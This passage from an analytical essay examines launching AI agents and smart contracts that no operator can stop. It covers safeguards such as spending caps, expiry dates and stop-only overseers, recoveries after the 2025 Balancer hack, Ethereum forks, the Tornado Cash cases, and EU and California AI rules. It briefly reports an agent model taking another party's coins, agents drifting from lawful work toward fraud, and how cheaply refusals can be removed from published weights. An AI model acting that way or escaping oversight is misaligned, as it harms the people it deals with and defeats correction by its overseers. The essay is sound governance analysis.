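Suppose an agent can only send up to $1,000 a month to one of ten charities that its donors have approved. If someone manipulates it completely, the worst result is that one charity gets $12,000 a year that donors might have preferred to divide. A developer could reasonably launch that agent without understanding its model very well. Now suppose the agent can also post whatever it likes to a million followers. It could promote a fraud or accuse an innocent person of a crime, and no simple rule can recognise every such post in advance. The developer would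 need strong evidence about the model itself before launching that agent, and nobody can yet provide such evidence.

The benefit of removing the off switch also has to justify the risk. TEE_HEE's developers wanted to show that an agent could run without human interference, and a week was enough for that. Making the arrangement permanent would have added a lot of risk for little further proof. The case for permanence is stronger for a charity agent if donors fear that its creator will later redirect their money. Even then, the donors only need protection from that redirection. They lose little if someone can stop the agent, as long as the remaining money still goes to the approved charities.

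### Safeguards that outlast the operator

Some limits keep working after the developer gives up control, as long as code outside the model enforces them. An instruction to the model is not enough, because someone may persuade the model to ignore it.

A short list of permitted actions gives the most protection, but one broad permission can undo that protection. For example, an agent that can pay anyone can hire people to do what it cannot do itself. Marino and Juels imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and publishes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Shutting down the agent would not end the scheme, because the contract would keep attracting victims. A developer who can't supervise an agent should therefore not let it publish contracts of its own.

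Spending caps limit how much an agent can lose or misuse. A daily cap of $100 still allows $36,500 a year, so an agent meant to run indefinitely also needs a limit on its total spending. Neither cap limits what other people lose. An agent can publish a post recommending a fraudulent token for almost nothing, and readers who buy the token could lose millions.

A built-in expiry date ends risks that the developer overlooked, though it can't undo harm the agent has already done. Running out of money can serve the same purpose, as with Suzuki's agent, which halts when its account is empty. But Suzuki warns that a third party could refill a malicious agent's account to keep it going. A fixed date is safer if the agent can't extend it or start a copy without one. The code should also specify where any remaining money goes, or that money may be stuck forever.

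A timed return of control, which TEE_HEE used, lets developers repair the agent instead of shutting it down. They can't stop any harm until the time is up, so the delay should be short for an agent that can do much damage. The proof of the agent's independence also ends when the developers get the passwords back, because observers can no longer tell whether the agent or a person wrote a new post.

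The last safeguard is an independent party who can stop the agent but can't change it. This is compatible with the main argument for autonomy, because someone who can only stop TEE_HEE can't write its posts, so readers could still trust that they were the agent's own. The party could misuse this power, for example by stopping a charity agent just before a donation the party disliked, but a public record of every stop would make such misuse easier to detect. Suzuki suggests letting a committee vote to pause an agent, though no such committee exists for Suzuki's own agent.

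Someone who can stop an agent may still fail to do so. Perez gives the example of a man who got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Harm from an agent is usually much less visible than this. The developer should therefore name a person or organisation to watch the agent, pay them for it, and agree with them beforehand on what would justify a stop.

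### The dispute over letting agents go

Nous Research argues in its post that a true agent must be independent of its developer, and that an agent is only a "sophisticated puppet" if it can't prove that it alone controls its accounts. This is a sound argument about honesty towards the agent's audience, but it doesn't show that nobody should be able to stop the agent. TEE_HEE's developers made sure that they could stop theirs.

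*Self-Sovereign Agent* warns about the risks of agents that support themselves and doesn't advocate building them. Its main concern is that these agents would both need income and be able to adapt. An agent that starts with lawful work may discover that spam or fraud pays better and gradually move towards it. Better training could make this less likely but couldn't rule it out.

The concern is plausible because the agent in the Polish experiment earned little from honest work, and in the Sepolia case a model took someone else's coins when it ran out of its own. Neither case is evidence that agents usually turn to crime, but a developer can avoid the problem by paying an agent's costs from a fixed fund instead of telling it to earn its own survival.

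Profit may give developers a reason to keep some control. *Self-Sovereign Agent* predicts that early agents will share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the agents' income, because both arrangements benefit the developers. A developer who shares an agent's only wallet can weaken or stop the agent by withdrawing the money. Someone who launches an agent as an experiment, or to make a point, has no such reason to keep a share.

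Marino and Juels want developers to test agents and put limits in place before giving the agents access to cryptocurrency, since adding limits afterwards may be impossible. They accept that their fears may prove exaggerated and that better training may make agents safe. In that case, a developer who waited can still launch later.

Hyperdimensional calls self-sovereign agents inevitable and describes meeting people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of these agents. Some see it as performance art, and others believe that computation can never be unsafe. Hyperdimensional says people may one day regard such releases as crimes, but opposes banning every self-sovereign agent, because a ban would shut lawful agents out of legitimate work and push them towards crime. It proposes instead giving each agent a permanent identifier, so that businesses could refuse to deal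 with harmful agents and freeze their assets.

That argument is about how to treat agents that already exist, so it isn't a reason for a developer to launch another. Even if someone will eventually release such an agent, the amount of harm still depends on how many agents there are and what limits are built into them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* draws a similar distinction, saying that central control affects "prevalence, not existence".

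Perez would go further and require anyone who can halt an agent, at each place where it runs, to keep that ability. He examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to launch an agent without an off switch.

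## What is left after control is gone: rescue, replacement and legal responsibility

When a developer can no longer fix a system, other people may still be able to limit the damage. After thieves attacked Balancer in November 2025, rescuers recovered or protected roughly $50 million. Most of it came back because others used powers over a token or a blockchain, which Balancer itself had never had.

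### Moving users to a replacement

A developer who can't repair a contract can publish a corrected one and ask users to move, as Liquity did in 2025, but this helps only people who see the request and can act on it. When Balancer's plan for returning rescued money, written by Xeonus and 0xDanko, was discussed, one of the drafters expected that owners would never claim a large part of the money because the pools were so old. Depositors who don't collect money they are owed are unlikely to have noticed a request to move it.

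Other software also holds many deposits. At the time of the attack, services such as Aura held a significant share of the affected pool tokens for their own users, who had to withdraw from Aura before they could do anything else. Before a team deletes its keys, it should find out which contracts hold its deposits and whether anyone can move them.

The developer may still run the website that most people use to reach the contract. It can post a warning there and remove the deposit button, but anyone can still call the contract directly.

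### Friendly hackers

A flaw that lets a thief take money from a contract usually lets anyone else take it too. White-hat hackers use the flaw to take the money first and then return it. Without the owners' permission, this looks much like theft, so Balancer had adopted the standard SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement before the attack. It promises rescuers 10% of what they recover, up to $1 million per rescue. They must return everything before they are paid, give their full legal name, and pass identity and sanctions checks.

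Six outside rescuers recovered about $3.86 million, of which one rescuer on the Polygon blockchain recovered $2.68 million. Three rescuers on the Arbitrum blockchain, who recovered only about $49,000 between them, gave up their rewards by not identifying themselves. The other three were due about $380,000 in rewards. Balancer and Certora rescued another $4.11 million. Certora got no reward because it already worked for Balancer.

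The cap made no difference here because it affects only rescues above $10 million. It could matter a lot in a larger rescue. Someone able to take $50 million would earn $1 million, or 2%, for giving it back.

Some users objected to the identity checks. They feared the checks would deter future rescuers, whose names could leak to the criminals they had thwarted. But without checks, Balancer might pay a reward to a thief who returned part of the stolen funds, or to someone under sanctions.

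The plan returns the money rescued from each pool only to that pool's depositors, so depositors in pools that nobody rescued get nothing. Depositors in two such pools asked and were told this. Those who are owed money have 180 days to claim it, and must first release Balancer's organisations from liability. One user asked why Balancer didn't send the money directly, since the blockchain already showed who had owned what. The plan's drafter replied that a claim period would show how much money people had abandoned, and voters could then consider sharing it among the other victims.

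A team is better off settling such questions before anyone has lost money, because afterwards every answer favours some victims over others. Somebody must also remain to receive the rescued money and pay the rewards. If the developers delete their keys and disband, a friendly hacker may have nowhere to send the money.

### Powers that other people still hold

The largest recovery came from StakeWise, which issues two of the tokens that the thief had taken, osETH and osGNO. According to DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*, the seven members of StakeWise's emergency multisig gave their own wallet temporary power over the tokens, destroyed those in the thief's wallet, created the same number in their own, and then removed that power. crypto.news (2025) reports that StakeWise recovered 73.5% of the stolen osETH and that the thief had already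 exchanged the rest, worth about $7 million.

Two blockchains also intervened. On one of them, Berachain, thieves had drained about $12 million from BEX, its copy of Balancer. Berachain's validators, the operators who approve its transactions, stopped the network. They then prepared a hard fork, a rule change that every operator has to adopt to stay on the same ledger. According to The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025), the new rules stopped the addresses involved from moving the stolen tokens off the network.

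The person holding the tokens ran a trading bot, claimed to be a friendly hacker, and offered to return everything. In a statement quoted by MEXC, the Berachain Foundation confirmed the return of about $12.8 million and mentioned a possible reward. Nobody can tell whether the holder would have been as cooperative if they could still have moved the tokens. Gnosis Chain, another blockchain, also used a hard fork in December to recover $9.4 million, according to Whale Alert's *Gnosis Chain hard-forks to recover $9.4M frozen in Nov. Balancer exploit* (2025).

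| Who acted | What they used | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside friendly hackers | The flaw itself | $3.9 million |
| Balancer and Certora | The flaw itself | $4.1 million, none of it yet stolen |
| StakeWise | Administrative power over its own tokens | $19.7 million, by Balancer's later valuation |
| Berachain | A halt and a hard fork, followed by the holder's cooperation | $12.8 million |
| Gnosis Chain | A hard fork | $9.4 million |

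About $42 million of the total, or 84%, depended on someone with special powers over a token or a blockchain. Excluding the $4.1 million that was never stolen, the rescuers recovered a little over a third of the roughly $128 million lost. That share is approximate because the sources valued the tokens at different times.

Deleting an admin key often leaves the power to intervene with someone else. Users of a contract that has no administrator still depend on the issuers of the tokens in it and on the operators of the blockchain it runs on. How much they depend on the operators varies between blockchains. In The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025), Berachain's co-founder, Smokey The Bera, acknowledges that the network is less decentralised than Ethereum. This made it easier to halt the network for the emergency fork, but the same operators could halt it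 for a worse reason. A team that wants nobody to be able to interfere with its contract has to consider which blockchain it launches on, as well as who has the keys.

StakeWise soon decided to give up this power, even though it had worked well. StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* argues that attackers might trick or hack the multisig and use its power to create and destroy tokens in other people's wallets. Giving up ownership meant that StakeWise could never again give a new contract control over osETH, which limits how the token can develop. The proposal delayed the step for osGNO because a planned feature still needed that kind of access. Voters approved the proposal unanimously in December 2025, according to DefiLlama's *StakeWise*.

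One successful rescue doesn't prove that StakeWise should have kept this power. The multisig saved about $20 million, but a thief who controlled it could have created tokens without limit. A few months later, attackers took over Drift by tricking a similar council. StakeWise could have considered a narrower power, like Compound's pause guardian. If the multisig had only been able to freeze a suspicious balance for a week while token holders voted on it, it could still have stopped the thief from selling the remaining tokens.

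### Two requests to change Ethereum

Ethereum's users have twice faced a major request to change the ledger because a single contract had failed. They agreed the first time and refused the second.

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in it to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a copy of the fund. Under the contract's rules the attacker couldn't withdraw the ether for several weeks, which left time to debate a response. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported a hard fork. On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether, from the fund and its copies, into a new contract from which investors could withdraw. Some people rejected the change and kept running the old ledger, which became Ethereum Classic.

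The second case began in November 2017 with wallets made by the company Parity. Hundreds of them relied on one shared contract for their code, and Parity had left that contract without an owner. Someone took ownership of it and destroyed it, which froze 587 wallets containing 513,774 ether, then worth about $150 million. In April 2018 a Parity developer proposed restoring the missing code and changing nothing else. In another informal vote, weighted by ether, about 55% opposed the plan and 39% supported it. Ethereum never adopted it.

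The Parity repair was the simpler of the two, and no thief had a competing claim to the money. But The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so a large share of Ethereum's users stood to lose, and they had a deadline. The frozen wallets held about 0.5% of all ether. More than half of that belonged to a project led by one of Parity's own founders, so some people saw the request as a favour for insiders. Many also feared splitting Ethereum again and having to judge every later accident too.

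A developer therefore can't count on a fork as a backup. Whether people agree to one depends on how many of them lost money, how urgent the problem is and how much they trust whoever is asking, and the developer controls very little of this. It would also be wrong to promise users that nobody can ever change the contract, since the blockchain's operators still can if enough of them agree.

### Tornado Cash: the code and its developers

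Developers often hope that giving up control will also end their legal responsibility. The best-known test of that hope is Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' deposits. When it launched in 2019, its developers could update the pools that held users' money. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants (Willett, 2024, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*). At least 20 contracts became permanently unchangeable.

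The developers left parts of the system around the pools open to change. They announced a token, TORN, whose holders could vote on optional features but not alter the pools. They also made a changeable registry of relayers, third parties who pay a user's transaction fee so that paying it doesn't reveal the user's identity. Relayers usually paid a fee that went to TORN holders who had locked up their tokens.

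In August 2022 the US Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using.

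The Treasury also argued that its regulations count contracts and services as property. The court replied that a contract needs two parties, and that no one is on the other side of an unchangeable program. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett answered that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, whereas the developers could not have stopped North Korea from using the pools. He also rejected the argument that the pools were a service, because a service involves human effort and he saw the code as a tool that people use. The pools kept working after the sanctions, so the hackers could still get their money.

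This is a legal benefit of giving up control, but a narrow one. The ruling covers only the unchangeable contracts and binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court pointed out that developers could disconnect a changeable contract, and it didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity the government could sanction. Its reasoning depends on the loss of control being permanent, so a developer who had secretly kept a way to regain control would probably not benefit. The court also acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions law, but left any change to Congress. The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court.

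In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court held the developers responsible for how their tool worked, including its lack of any means to stop criminals from using it. Pertsev appealed. US prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Storm's lawyers argued that he couldn't have run a money transmitting business because he had no control over the money. Judge Katherine Polk Failla let the case go ahead in September 2024, finding that the law did not require such control.

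In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It couldn't agree on the more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm asked Failla to acquit him, and she heard arguments in April 2026, as DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges. With the acquittal motion still pending in late August, Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Unless she overturns the conviction, Storm faces up to five years in prison on that count regardless of the retrial's outcome, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

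Giving up the keys thus helped to free the pools from sanctions but didn't protect the developers from prosecution. Prosecutors could point to what Storm and his colleagues had built, promoted and kept running, including the website that most people used to reach the pools. In April 2022 the developers had added a filter to that website to block sanctioned addresses, but users could avoid it by calling the contracts directly. A developer who keeps a website to warn or block users therefore keeps some legal risk. Abandoning the website would remove a useful safeguard without ending responsibility for earlier decisions.

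Buterin's argument that control is becoming a liability fits the sanctions ruling better than the criminal cases. Congress may still change the criminal law. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* describes a bipartisan bill from February 2026 that would protect people who write code from criminal prosecution.

### Legal duties after releasing weights

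There is less case law for AI developers but there are more written rules. The main rules in Europe and California apply whether or not a developer can still control its model, and most concern what the developer does before or at release.

The EU's AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It lifts these two duties if the developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's design and use, under a free and open-source licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

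The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models have to test them (including adversarially), reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks, because a model is hard to monitor after its weights are public. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, reportedly committed to following the code.

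People who alter a published model often have no such duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and making a model stop refusing requests takes far less than that.

A developer can prohibit certain uses in a licence but can seldom find or stop the people who ignore the prohibition. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

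California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as a release, so open-weight models are not exempt, although a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

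Neither law bans publishing weights or requires developers to be able to recall them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down the copies they controlled, but no others. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

### Agents without an operator

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule specifically about launching an agent that nobody operates. The AI Act assigns duties to whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service, so a developer can't escape them by giving up the off switch. For high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, the Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. An agent with no off switch would fail that requirement. An agent that only posts messages or gives money to charity would usually not count as high-risk, and its developer would mainly have to make sure people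 know they are dealing with AI.

SB 53 comes close to addressing this subject because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The law requires the largest developers to plan for that risk, but it doesn't cover a small team that builds an agent on someone else's model. Small teams have launched most of the agents meant to run without an operator.

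Even if a developer has clearly broken the law, a court can fine or imprison them but can't make them stop an agent they no longer control. An order to stop the agent would have to go to whoever supplies its computers, model or money, and those suppliers may be in several countries.
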